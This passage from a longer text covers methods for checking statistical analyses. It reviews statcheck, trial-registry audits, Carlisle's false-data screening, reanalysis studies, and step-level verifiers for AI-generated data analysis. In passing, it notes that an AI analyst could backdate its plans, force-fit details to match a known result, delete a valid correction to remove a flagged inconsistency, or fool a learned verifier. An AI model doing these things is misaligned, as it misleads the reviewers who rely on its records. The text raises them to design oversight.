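Most results that statcheck misses are in a format it can't read. Böschen showed that it overlooks a result if the author uses a semicolon instead of a comma, or prints an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. It can also mistake other statistics, such as R², for a chi-squared test. Böschen recommends not using it. That seems too strict for a free check that takes about a second, as long as a person looks at each flag and nobody takes a lack of flags as proof that the statistics are correct. Schmidt himself thought it useful for finding typing errors before publication.

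The format is a bigger obstacle for medical papers, because few journals outside psychology use it. Statcheck would probably have found no results it could check in the octreotide paper. A person can still recalculate the paper's numbers, but has to know which test it used. With 50 patients per group, the plain chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.37, not the 0.55 in the paper. The chi-squared test with a continuity correction and Fisher's exact test, which are more cautious, both give 0.55. A checker who tried only the plain test would have criticised a correct number. The wrong confidence interval is easier to spot, because its centre should be the observed difference of 6 but is 9.5.

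### Comparing trials with their registered outcomes

A report can mislead even when all its numbers are correct, if its authors have changed their measure of success. To guard against this, medical researchers have to enter a trial's planned outcomes in a public, time-stamped register before they start. CONSORT, the reporting checklist for randomised trials, tells them to report every planned outcome and explain any changes.

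Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether this happens in five leading medical journals, all of which endorse CONSORT. They examined all 67 trials the journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol (the trial's detailed plan) dated before the trial began or, if there was none, used the register entry from that time. The researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched the paper and its appendices for each one. A second researcher checked the result, and a senior colleague then repeated the work. If the trial's authors had openly declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. Checking each trial took one to seven hours.

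The team found 818 planned secondary outcomes, and the papers reported 55% of them. The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes, which researchers mainly use to judge a treatment. They also contained 365 unplanned outcomes that the authors had not declared as new. Whenever a trial had an undeclared discrepancy, the team sent the journal a short letter of correction.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
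|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |

In total, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a letter, but one missing secondary outcome was enough to require one. The *New England Journal of Medicine* got nearly all its primary outcomes right, and 20 of its trials still needed letters. More worryingly, 13 of the 67 trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues did not examine whether the changes made treatments look better. They cite a 2015 review in which eight earlier studies had examined this, and found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in about half the trials.

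The coding seems to have been reliable. The team published all its data sheets, and by its own account the feedback revealed only two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. Both involved outcomes that were worded very differently in the papers than in the plan.

### How editors and authors replied

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter, and the *British Medical Journal* published its two only as online comments, though it formally corrected one trial. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unaffected, which a reader cannot verify without seeing the missing outcomes.

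In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the replies from 20 teams of authors. Goldacre and colleagues judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements, but they were not neutral, since they were a party to the argument. Some authors wrote that trials were hard work or that other issues mattered more. Others referred to a protocol that was not public.

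A few of the disagreements were about what counts as a plan. The PATHWAY-2 team, which tested drugs for high blood pressure, said it had fixed its analysis before "data lock and unblinding", that is, before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. Goldacre and colleagues answered that CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after a trial starts. Both points are reasonable. Someone who has not seen the results by treatment cannot choose an outcome because it favours a drug, so the team's rule prevents the most serious bias. But readers can check when a change was made only if the paper reports the change and its date. Another team objected that COMPare had counted each follow-up visit as a separate outcome, which produced 21 undeclared outcomes for a single trial. Choosing among six visits does give an analyst six chances of a significant result, so there is a reason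 to count them separately, though it may look pedantic.

Having a plan is not enough if nobody compares it with the report. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 psychology studies that had registered plans with 193 related studies that had not. The registered studies contained just as many statistical errors, and their share of positive results was no lower. The researchers chose whether to register, so the comparison doesn't prove that plans have no effect, but it gives little reason to treat a plan as a sign of quality.

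### What these checks do for AI-generated analysis

Recomputing numbers takes so little effort that an organisation can do it for every AI-generated report. Language models can also check results in formats that statcheck can't read. In *When the Math Doesn't Add Up, Can AI Do the First Pass*, Dobbins (2025) gave rows from a cancer study's tables to two OpenAI models that are now old. The stronger one recalculated key p-values and found that 8 of 34 patients is 23.5%, not 13.2%. AI reviewers that run code can do these checks more reliably.

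Such checks may find little, however, because the AI in the study by Wu and colleagues rarely miscopied a number. When a model formula is wrong, the hazard ratio, its confidence interval and its p-value all come from the same wrong model and agree with each other, so a clean result shows only that the AI copied its numbers correctly.

GRIM is even less useful here, because AI analysts often work with large datasets. With 5,794 eyes, practically any percentage to one decimal place is possible. But the most common cause of GRIM failures in psychology is a wrong number of participants, and it is still worth checking that the number of patients in each table agrees with the stated exclusions. If the logs are available, comparing every number in the report with them is better, and would also reveal results that came from a different script than the one the AI supplied.

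False alarms need some care when the AI also fixes the flagged errors. AI analysts sometimes correct their p-values for multiple testing, as most of the models did in the simulated trial by Gunsilius and colleagues. A corrected p-value would look inconsistent next to an uncorrected test statistic. If the system then told the AI to remove all inconsistencies, the easiest solution would be to delete the correction. An AI analyst should therefore report both the corrected and uncorrected p-values, clearly labeled, and a person should find out which number is wrong before anything changes.

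Checking a report against its plan is more valuable than checking its numbers against each other, because it can reveal a search for significant results even when all the numbers are consistent. It works only if the plan was fixed before the analyst saw the data, and an AI can put any date on a plan it wrote afterwards. The organisation should store the plan with a time stamp where the AI cannot edit it, and only then release the outcome data. This also avoids a dispute like the one over PATHWAY-2, because the system's records show when the AI first had access to the outcomes.

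The safeguard is weaker for public data such as NHANES, because the researcher or the model may already know earlier results. Using data released after the model was trained would help, if any exist.

The COMPare team spent much of its time finding outcomes under different names, and some of the arguments were about follow-up visits. A plan that lists each outcome with its exact definition, time point and group of patients would therefore make the comparison much quicker. The reviewer can then mark every item as reported, changed with a reason, or missing, and list any analysis that was not in the plan. New analyses are acceptable if the report labels them as new. The reviewer still has to check the code separately, because good plans did not predict correct code in the eye study.

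Requiring a plan for each report would not have solved the problem with the 28 NHANES papers on depression, because each paper could have followed its own plan. An organisation that runs many AI analyses should keep every plan, including those for analyses it abandoned, so that a reviewer can see how many questions it asked of the same data.

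## Obtaining the data and code and rerunning the analysis

A reviewer who has only the report and the plan cannot tell whether the data are genuine or whether the code did what the report describes. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020), an editor at the journal, assessed 526 trials it received between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data more often when he had individual patient data, usually a spreadsheet with one row per patient. He found it in 44% of the 153 trials that came with individual patient data and in 2% of the other 373.

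### How Carlisle examined the trials

Carlisle started with the averages in each manuscript, because randomised groups that are extremely different or extremely alike in age, height or weight before treatment suggest that something is wrong. He calculated a p-value for each of these variables and combined them into one for the whole trial. This test would have missed 84% of the trials in which he eventually found false data, at the threshold of 0.01 that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had used to decide which trials to investigate.

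A typical spreadsheet gave him about 4,500 cells to check, while a typical paper reported averages for five of these variables. He coloured the cells by value so that repeated blocks stood out, and plotted each column in the order the authors had supplied it to find recurring sequences. Then he deleted the digits before the decimal point and looked again, because someone who copies a column and changes the whole numbers may leave the decimals as they were. He also counted last digits, recalculated the averages and statistical tests, and compared each trial with its protocol and with the authors' earlier papers.

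Carlisle counted impossible values and incorrect calculations as false, as well as copied data, so "false" did not necessarily mean fraudulent. He called a trial a "zombie" if the false data were so extensive that he thought a journal would have retracted it after publication. Zombies made up 26% of the trials with patient data and 1% of those without. The three he found from manuscripts alone were extreme cases. One reported 32 rates, and the number of patients behind each was even, which would happen about once in four billion if odd and even numbers were equally likely. Another had 21 incorrect p-values out of 23, and the third had copied data and graphs from a published paper.

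Carlisle also missed false data that he had access to. In one trial he noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. The journal published another trial before asking for its spreadsheet. The spreadsheet contained many copied segments, which Carlisle could see only after sorting the 536 rows by age, height and weight.

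### Separating the data from the suspicion

The comparison between 44% and 2% is confounded because patient data were not requested at random. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for data only when he was already suspicious, for example because of implausible results or an author's previous record. He asked for it in 16 of 314 trials. After that, the journal routinely requested data from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that the journal also requested data for every trial it had provisionally accepted.

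Carlisle's figures by country allow a fairer comparison. It counts every trial from those seven countries, with or without patient data, so it no longer matters which trials looked suspicious.

| Trials from the seven countries | February 2017 to March 2019 | March 2019 to March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 184 | 126 |
| Supplied patient data | 13 (7%) | 108 (86%) |
| Judged to contain false data | 12 (7%) | 50 (40%) |
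| Judged to be zombies | 8 (4%) | 34 (27%) |

This is still a before-and-after comparison, and Carlisle made all the judgements himself. He knew who the authors were and says he was less inclined to trust those who had already submitted a zombie. He may also have become better at spotting problems. Ioannidis (2020) points out in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* that no second rater checked the verdicts. A better study would have had two people judge each trial from the manuscript and then again from the data, without seeing the authors' names. But extra vigilance seems unlikely to explain a sixfold rise, especially as much of what Carlisle found, such as copied blocks of rows, was visible only in a spreadsheet.

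The 40% can't be assumed to hold for medical trials in general, because the seven countries were not a random sample. A clean spreadsheet also doesn't prove that a trial is sound. Ioannidis thinks Carlisle caught the clumsy manipulators and would have missed more skilful ones.

Bramley and colleagues went back to 209 trials from the later period. All 35 zombie trials had come with patient data, partly because a trial without such data had little chance of being judged a zombie. The researchers could not reliably tell the zombies from the other trials by size, number of authors or other features of the manuscript, so these features give a journal no easy way to pick out the trials whose data it needs to see.

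### When authors hand over data and code

None of those 209 manuscripts offered the authors' statistical code. *Anaesthesia* later tried asking for it. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) followed 68 trials whose authors the journal emailed during peer review. Authors supplied patient data for 59 trials (87%) but clearly supplied code for only 24 (35%). Several groups sent files labelled as code that were not code.

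In six trials (9%), authors who were asked for their data reported errors in their own manuscripts that they wanted to correct, before anyone had examined the data. There was no comparison group, and some authors might have found these errors anyway, but asking takes little effort and would be worthwhile even if it prompted only half of these reports.

Requests made after publication are much less successful. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in three leading journals that required authors to state whether they would share data. Authors said they would in 334 of the trials, but only two datasets were publicly available on a journal's website. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) found no link between introducing a similar policy and actual sharing.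 Authors have a reason to cooperate during review that disappears on publication. Bramley and colleagues note that the *BMJ* now requires authors to put their data and code in a public repository before it publishes their research.

### Repeating the main analyses of published trials

Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, tested what happens when outsiders use shared data. They found 37 trials in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* that fell under the journals' strict data-sharing policies. After sending each trial team up to four emails, they had usable data for 17 trials (46%, confidence interval 30% to 62%).

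One researcher then repeated the analysis of each trial's primary outcomes as the paper described it. In 14 of the 17 trials (82%), all the results matched. One paper described its methods too vaguely to repeat, and its authors did not reply. The other two had discrepancies:

- In a trial of a brief therapy to prevent suicide attempts, the paper described a standard survival analysis, which counts only a patient's first event. The code treated repeated attempts by the same patient as if they came from different people. After correction, the hazard ratio was still 0.17, and its interval widened slightly, from 0.07–0.46 to 0.06–0.49.
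- In a trial of electrical brain stimulation for back pain, one analysis included one patient more than the paper did, and some estimates differed. Naudet and colleagues call the differences slight, although the p-value for one pain score went from 0.58 to 0.13. The treatment showed no significant effect in either version.

Naudet and colleagues took the data as given and checked the calculations, while Carlisle looked for signs that the data were false, so their results look more reassuring than his but are not directly comparable. The trials they checked had also already passed review at two well-resourced journals, and authors who trust their results are probably more willing to share data. If we include the trials whose authors sent nothing usable, outsiders could fully confirm the main results of only 14 out of 37.

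Almost all the datasets were also cleaned and ready to analyse, so the reanalysis started after most decisions about data preparation had been made. Those decisions can matter more than the choice of statistical model. Naudet and colleagues cite Study 329, a trial reported as showing that the antidepressant paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. When other researchers reanalysed the trial from the original forms doctors had filled in for each case, they found that the drug did not work and had serious safety problems.

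Code makes this work much easier. Of the 17 trials, Naudet and colleagues had code for only seven and had to ask authors for further information on six. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on data sharing, describes a similar study of 35 articles with reusable data. Researchers reproduced 11 without help and 11 more with the authors' help. The other 13 each had at least one number that they could not reproduce. The review adds that reproducibility was much higher when authors had shared code as well as data.

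### *JAMA*'s independent statisticians

In July 2005, *JAMA* went beyond requesting data and required a statistician at an academic institution to independently analyse the data of every industry-sponsored study. There were rumours that drug companies would boycott the journal.

*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the trials with any commercial funding or support that *JAMA* and two rival journals published in the three years before the rule and the three years after it.

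| Journal | Industry trials before | Industry trials after |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 of 178 (60%) | 63 of 133 (47%) |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 of 258 (60%) | 196 of 276 (71%) |
| *The Lancet* | 106 of 199 (53%) | 129 of 210 (61%) |

(The percentages printed in the paper are different because they are not shares of each period's trials.)

Companies may have sent their trials to journals with looser requirements. Wager and colleagues could not confirm this because *JAMA* did not supply acceptance rates by funding source, so the fall could have come from fewer submissions, more rejections or both. A boycott also doesn't explain well why trials paid for entirely by industry fell by only a fifth, from 49 to 39, while jointly funded trials, which academic statisticians usually analysed already, fell from 23 to 5.

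Nobody measured whether the trials that *JAMA* did publish became more reliable. The journal dropped the rule in 2013 because it had found no significant changes in study results, according to *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*. That could mean the companies' analyses were already correct. It could also mean that companies checked their work more carefully when they knew someone would repeat it, or submitted their weaker trials to other journals. In the last two cases, the independent analyses would change few results even though the rule was working.

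An organisation that reruns some AI-generated analyses should expect the same problem. If it reruns only those from projects that go through the official system, people in a hurry can use a personal chatbot account instead, and the checked analyses will look better while the overall quality stays the same.

### Three questions about a rerun

"The analysis is reproducible" can mean several things, so it helps to ask three questions separately.

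| Question | How a reviewer answers it | An error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | Run it on a different computer, starting from the original data | The code runs but selects the wrong patients |
| Does it give the reported numbers? | Compare the output with the numbers in the report | The formula is wrong, and the report copies its result correctly |
| Is it the right analysis? | Compare the code with the plan and the research question | The reviewer shares the analyst's misunderstanding |

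A rerun answers only the first two. Suppose the wrong confidence interval in the octreotide trial, 0 to 19, came from a faulty formula in a script. Anyone who reran the script would get 0 to 19 and could report that the result was reproducible. The code in the suicide-prevention trial would also have kept producing the same numbers. Naudet and colleagues found the fault by reading the code and seeing that it did not match the methods section.

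Even the first two questions can take a lot of work. *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a test of AI systems that check social science papers, points out that the files of a single study may combine several programming languages and data formats. But a failure to reproduce the results is informative, because if the code and data are complete and the output still differs from the report, something is wrong with either the output or the report.

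For the third question, the reviewer needs something to compare the code with, such as a registered analysis plan. Bramley and colleagues found that only 11 of the 209 trials they examined (5%) had registered one detailed enough to compare with the published analysis. A reviewer can also ask someone else to analyse the data from scratch, but a different answer is harder to interpret, because competent analysts make different choices. Phillips and colleagues warn that many errors would escape busy reviewers even if they had all the data and code.

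### Experiments with AI systems

Checking published code is laborious, so researchers have tested whether AI can do some of it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 288 researchers, who worked in 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce certain results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks, which are alternative analyses that show whether a result depends on a particular choice.

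Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. People in the AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper, code or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old.

Human-only teams reproduced the results in 94% of cases, AI-assisted teams in 91% and AI-led teams in 37%. The 37% figure is weak evidence about current systems. The more interesting result is that AI-assisted teams reproduced numbers about as well as human-only teams but found significantly fewer major coding errors. The organisers already knew of errors in some of the papers, including incorrectly merged datasets and code that did not match the article. Finding such errors is part of the third question. The AI-assisted teams may have found fewer because they read less of the code themselves, though the experiment did not establish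 the reason.

An earlier working paper version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), reports that AI-assisted teams still found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led ones. It also reports that AI-led teams were 25 percentage points behind in proposing good robustness checks and 33 points behind in carrying them out.

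Newer models can do much more without help. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data, the paper and one central claim from each of 180 published studies. The model had to write its own code and was told not to reuse the published statistics. It analyzed each study five times and produced a usable estimate for 169 of them.

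In 80% of those studies, the model reached the same conclusion as the original paper. But its estimate was close to the paper's in only 24%, where "close" means within 0.05 on the scale of Cohen's d, a standardised difference between two groups. GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 produced close estimates slightly more often (34% and 31%) and matched the original conclusions about as often.

Many of the mismatches were probably not the model's fault. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the model analysed data from a later attempt to repeat the study, which could give a different answer even if the code was correct. In 82 studies that human analysts had also reanalysed, most of them with original data, the model came close to the published estimate in 40% and the human analysts in 28%. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% and the human analysts in 83%. This doesn't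 show that the model was more accurate, because the human analysts were free to choose another defensible method, while the model had the paper to guide it.

More worryingly, the same study found that removing the methods section made no difference to the share of close estimates, and that giving the model only the abstract lowered it by just two percentage points, to 22%. The share should have fallen further if the model had been carefully following the published method. The model may have chosen a standard analysis each time, or it may have memorized some of these studies in training, as the model in the eye study by Wu and colleagues had. Either way, its agreement with a paper is weak evidence that the paper's particular method was right.

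Anyone who knows the published number can also adjust unclear details until the result matches. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) calls this "force-fitting". It compares an AI system with a human team that spent about 45 hours reproducing a 1996 sociology paper. The AI did about as well overall, and better on two of the three tables and the figure. The human team reported that the 1996 paper left key details open, such as how to construct a scale of racism, creating a risk of arbitrary choices. An AI that repeats another AI's analysis should therefore get the question, the data and the plan, but not the result.

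Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues with current models. The evidence supports using AI to run code, compare its output with the report and produce a second analysis. There is much weaker evidence that AI helps people find coding errors that rerunning the code simply repeats.

### What an AI analyst can hand over

Human authors often have no complete record to share. They may have clicked through menus, lost an old script or forgotten which models they tried first. An AI analyst works through commands that a computer can store, so an organisation can require a full record before anyone reads the report. The AI teams in Brodeur's experiment had to submit their entire conversations with ChatGPT, and a similar rule for AI analysts could cover:

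- the original data file and every script, including the ones that prepared the data
- the versions of the software and the AI model
- a log of every command, error message and output, with times
- every analysis the AI tried, including those it abandoned
- a list linking each number in the report to the script that produced it.

The system that runs the AI, not the AI itself, should save this record. A reviewer or a program can then run the final scripts on a clean computer, starting from the original file, and compare the output with the report. Starting from a dataset the AI has already cleaned would repeat the main limitation of Naudet and colleagues' work.

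Carlisle never saw the patients' records, so he had to infer from suspicious patterns that numbers were false. An organisation that supplied the data itself can match every row in the AI's working file to a row in the original, and any patient or measurement without a match needs an explanation. This would catch data that the AI invented or duplicated, though it can't show that the original data were genuine.

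The record of abandoned analyses matters most when an AI has searched for a finding, as in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. Rerunning the one model the AI reported would reproduce the p-value but would not reveal the other 99 models.

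## Checking AI reasoning step by step

A complete record of an AI's commands and output can run to thousands of lines, and someone has to find the errors in it. Researchers have trained AI systems to do this checking, mostly on mathematics problems, where it is easy to tell whether the final answer is right. These systems work well for mathematics but much less well for data analysis.

### Errors add up along a chain

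Suppose an analysis has ten steps and an AI gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one analysis in five would then contain an error, even though each step looks reliable. For 95% of analyses to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Some errors do little harm, like the boundary error in the eye study by Wu and colleagues, but nobody could have known how little harm that error did without finding it first.

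If a checker catches half of the errors at each step and someone corrects them, the error rate per step falls to 1%, and 90% of analyses end up fully correct. But false alarms also add up. A checker that wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of flawless ten-step analyses (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A person then has to investigate each alarm, or the AI may change a step that was right.

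### How a step-level verifier works

A step-level verifier is usually a language model that estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. Machine-learning researchers call it a process reward model because developers can also use its scores as rewards when they train another model. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes one built at OpenAI for competition mathematics.

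The researchers first trained a model to write its solutions with one step per line. People then labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The verifier learned to predict these labels from the problem and the steps so far, and could then estimate the probability that each step of a new solution was correct.

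The labels counted only up to the first wrong step in a solution. After a mistake, it is unclear what "correct" should mean for a later step that follows logically from it. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake, so recording where the mistake is takes little extra work. In a data analysis, reviewers therefore have to start checking again from the corrected step, because the first error may have hidden others.

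To compare whole solutions, the developers have to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. If a verifier gives the seven steps of an analysis scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.99 and 0.90, the weak fifth step pulls the product down to 0.32 but leaves the average at 0.88. However, multiplying also gives long solutions lower scores even when nothing is wrong with them. Twenty steps at 0.98 each give only 0.67. Anyone correcting an analysis should look at the individual scores anyway.

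Human labels are expensive, so developers often generate labels automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common method. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six out of eight reach it, the step scores 0.75. Like an outcome-level check, this method needs a known answer. Because it measures whether a step leads to the right answer, an error that doesn't change the answer could get nearly full marks.

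Some newer verifiers write an analysis of the step before they give a verdict. Developers can train a model to do this or prompt an existing one.

### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of two ways to train a model on written reasoning. In outcome supervision, the model receives feedback only on whether its final answer was right. In process supervision, it receives information about the steps, such as human labels or worked solutions to imitate. The DeepMind researchers used school-level word problems with whole-number answers.

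In one comparison, a model trained on final answers got 16.6% of problems wrong, and one trained on worked solutions got a similar 14.8% wrong. But some solutions that reached the right answer contained errors that checking only the answer would have missed. When people read these solutions, they found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of those from the first model and 4.4% of those from the second.

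Those percentages are averages over raters who often disagreed. The figures were 2.1% and 0.6% when counting only solutions that both raters faulted, and 22.8% and 8.3% when counting those that either rater faulted. The raters were checking school arithmetic and had a correct solution beside them. People checking a statistical analysis would probably disagree more often, because it may have several defensible versions.

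Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. In one test, they had each verifier choose among 100 solutions to each of a set of recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The step-level verifier picked a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

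The comparison was not quite fair, because the two verifiers had been trained on different sets of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, and the step-level labels still gave clearly better results. Those labels came from their large verifier, since human ones would have cost too much. The models are very old now, but the experiments remain good evidence that a verifier can learn more from labels on each step than from labels on final answers.

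Process supervision also has drawbacks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step rewards are harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier for a model to exploit if developers specify them badly.

### Verifiers do worse on data analysis

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such verifiers also work for data analysis. An AI analyst attempted each task in DABStep, a set of 450 data-analysis problems, up to 16 times, and different methods then each chose one attempt. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right.

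| Method of choosing | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 34.7% | 38.0% |
| Small verifier trained on mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 29.6% | 24.0% |
| General step-level verifier (GenPRM) | 32.7% | 34.2% |
| The AI analyst's own model as verifier | 35.6% | 39.8% |
| DataPRM, a verifier trained on data analysis | 37.1% | 40.9% |

None of the six existing step-level verifiers that Qiu and colleagues tested did as well as taking the most common answer. The four that were trained for mathematics or general reasoning and don't write out an analysis before judging all did worse with 16 attempts than with four, including the largest. More attempts include more wrong analyses that look convincing, and a poor verifier picks them.

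Qiu and colleagues found two main causes. The verifiers missed silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. In one case the AI analyst reported mapping a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around planned roads and saving the image. The zone was missing from the image, but the verifier marked the step as correct because the code had run. The verifiers were also too harsh on harmless exploration. An AI analyst that guesses a column name, gets an error message and then looks up the right name loses only a few seconds, but the verifiers often treated the guess as fatal.

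DataPRM addresses both problems. It can run its own code on the data and open files and images before it scores a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for an error that ruins the analysis, and 0.5 for an error that the AI analyst can notice and correct.

But its advantage is small. With 16 attempts to choose from, DataPRM was right on 13 more of the 450 tasks than the most common answer was, and on five more than the AI analyst's own model. On a second test of 78 tasks, DataPRM was right on 20 and the most common answer on 18. Being able to run code helped most when there were few attempts. With four, the version that could run code scored 36.7% and the version that couldn't scored 33.8%, but with 16 the gap was under one point. Qiu and colleagues call this kind of interaction critical, which seems too strong given the gap at 16 attempts, though the direction of the effect fits what else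 is known about silent errors.

Even when the best verifier chose from 16 attempts at each task, the chosen answer was wrong in 59% of the tasks. This is partly because the AI analyst, which is now old, produced no correct attempt for some tasks. Choosing the best of 16 attempts also differs from deciding whether one analysis is good enough to use. These results support using a step-level verifier to point a human reviewer to suspicious steps, but not using its approval as a substitute for review.

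### A worked example with two eyes per patient

This hypothetical trial has a fault that most checks would miss. It randomly assigns 50 patients to a new treatment and 50 to an old one. Each patient receives the same treatment in both eyes, and the outcome is how many more letters each eye can read on a chart afterwards. An AI analyst receives the data with one row per eye.

| Step | What the record contains | What an ordinary check finds |
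|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the new treatment improve vision more than the old one? | Clear |
| Design | 100 randomised patients, both eyes treated | Sound |
| Analysis plan | Compare the average gains with a t-test | Reasonable, though it does not mention patients with two eyes |
| Data preparation | 200 rows, none missing or duplicated | Correct |
| Model | A t-test on 200 rows | The code runs |
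| Numbers | Difference of 4.4 letters, standard error 2.0, p = 0.03 | The numbers agree with each other |
| Conclusion | The new treatment improves vision significantly more | Follows from the p-value |

The fault is in the model step. A t-test assumes the rows are independent, but a patient who gains a lot in one eye usually gains a lot in the other. Suppose the correlation between a patient's two eyes is 0.8, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always change together.

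If σ² is the variance of the gain in a single eye and ρ is the correlation, the average of a patient's two eyes has a variance of

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2.

The t-test on 200 rows in effect treats ρ as zero and uses σ²/2, so the true variance is 1 + ρ, or 1.8, times the variance used in the analysis.

The difference between the groups is still 4.4 letters, but its standard error should be 2.0 × √1.8, or 2.68, because the 200 eyes contain only as much information as about 111 independent ones. As a result, z falls from 2.2 to 1.64, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.10. The 95% confidence interval was 0.5 to 8.3 letters and becomes −0.9 to 9.7, so the trial no longer rules out that the new treatment is slightly worse. If the treatments were equally good, an analysis using the uncorrected standard error would produce a significant difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

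Rerunning the script gives 0.03 again, and so does recomputing the p-value from the printed test statistic, because both rely on the same wrong standard error. Repeating the analysis with another AI might not help, since the AI runs in the eye study had the same fault as the published code.

To find the error, someone has to examine the model and check what each row of data represents and whether the rows are independent. A careful reader might find it from the report alone if the report gives the degrees of freedom. An ordinary t-test on 200 eyes has 198 degrees of freedom, while one on 100 patients has at most 98. The error is easy to correct by averaging the measurements from each patient's two eyes and running the same test on the 100 averages.

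The right correction depends on the design. Suppose instead that each of the 100 patients had received the new treatment in one eye and the old one in the other. The code could be the same, but the similarity between the eyes would make the comparison more precise, and the true variance would be 1 − ρ, or 0.2, times the variance used in the analysis. The same 4.4-letter difference would give a z of 4.9. A verifier can't tell the two trials apart from the code alone, but it can by checking in the data whether both of a patient's eyes are in the same treatment group.

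### What makes a step checkable

A machine can check a step completely if someone has stated exactly what counts as correct and the machine has all the information it needs. Formal proofs are the clearest case. Every line has to follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can accept or reject it by applying the rules, without any knowledge of the subject. Someone could formally prove the variance formula for two eyes, but the proof would not show that the formula suits a particular trial, because that depends on how the doctors assigned the treatments.

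*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes verifiers that predict whether a step is correct from programs that test it. A process reward model is the first kind, so it can be wrong, and another model can learn to fool it. The paper's alternative, a "contract", needs no labelled steps. It is a programmed check based on what each building block of a program is declared to accept and return.

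For the trial above, an organisation could write a similar rule to stop the analysis if a patient number appears in more than one row and the model does not account for the repetition. Somebody would still have to decide that the unit of analysis is the patient rather than the eye, but only once, when writing the plan. A program could then apply the rule to every analysis. The rule should also require the column of patient numbers, because if data preparation had removed it, the program would treat the 200 rows as unrelated.

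Most steps of an analysis are partly checkable by machine.

| Step | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the data contain the necessary variables | Whether the answer would be useful |
| Design | Whether the group sizes and dates match the trial's records | Whether the control group is suitable |
| Analysis plan | Whether every outcome has a definition and a time point, and whether the plan predates the data | Whether the outcomes matter to patients |
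| Data preparation | Row counts, units, duplicates, and eligibility rules at their exact boundaries | What to do about a patient who died on the first night |
| Model | Whether the formula contains the planned variables and no excluded ones | Which confounders to include, and whether the assumptions are reasonable |
| Numbers | Nearly everything | Whether a surprising result needs another look |
| Conclusion | Whether its numbers match the output | Whether the wording is too strong |

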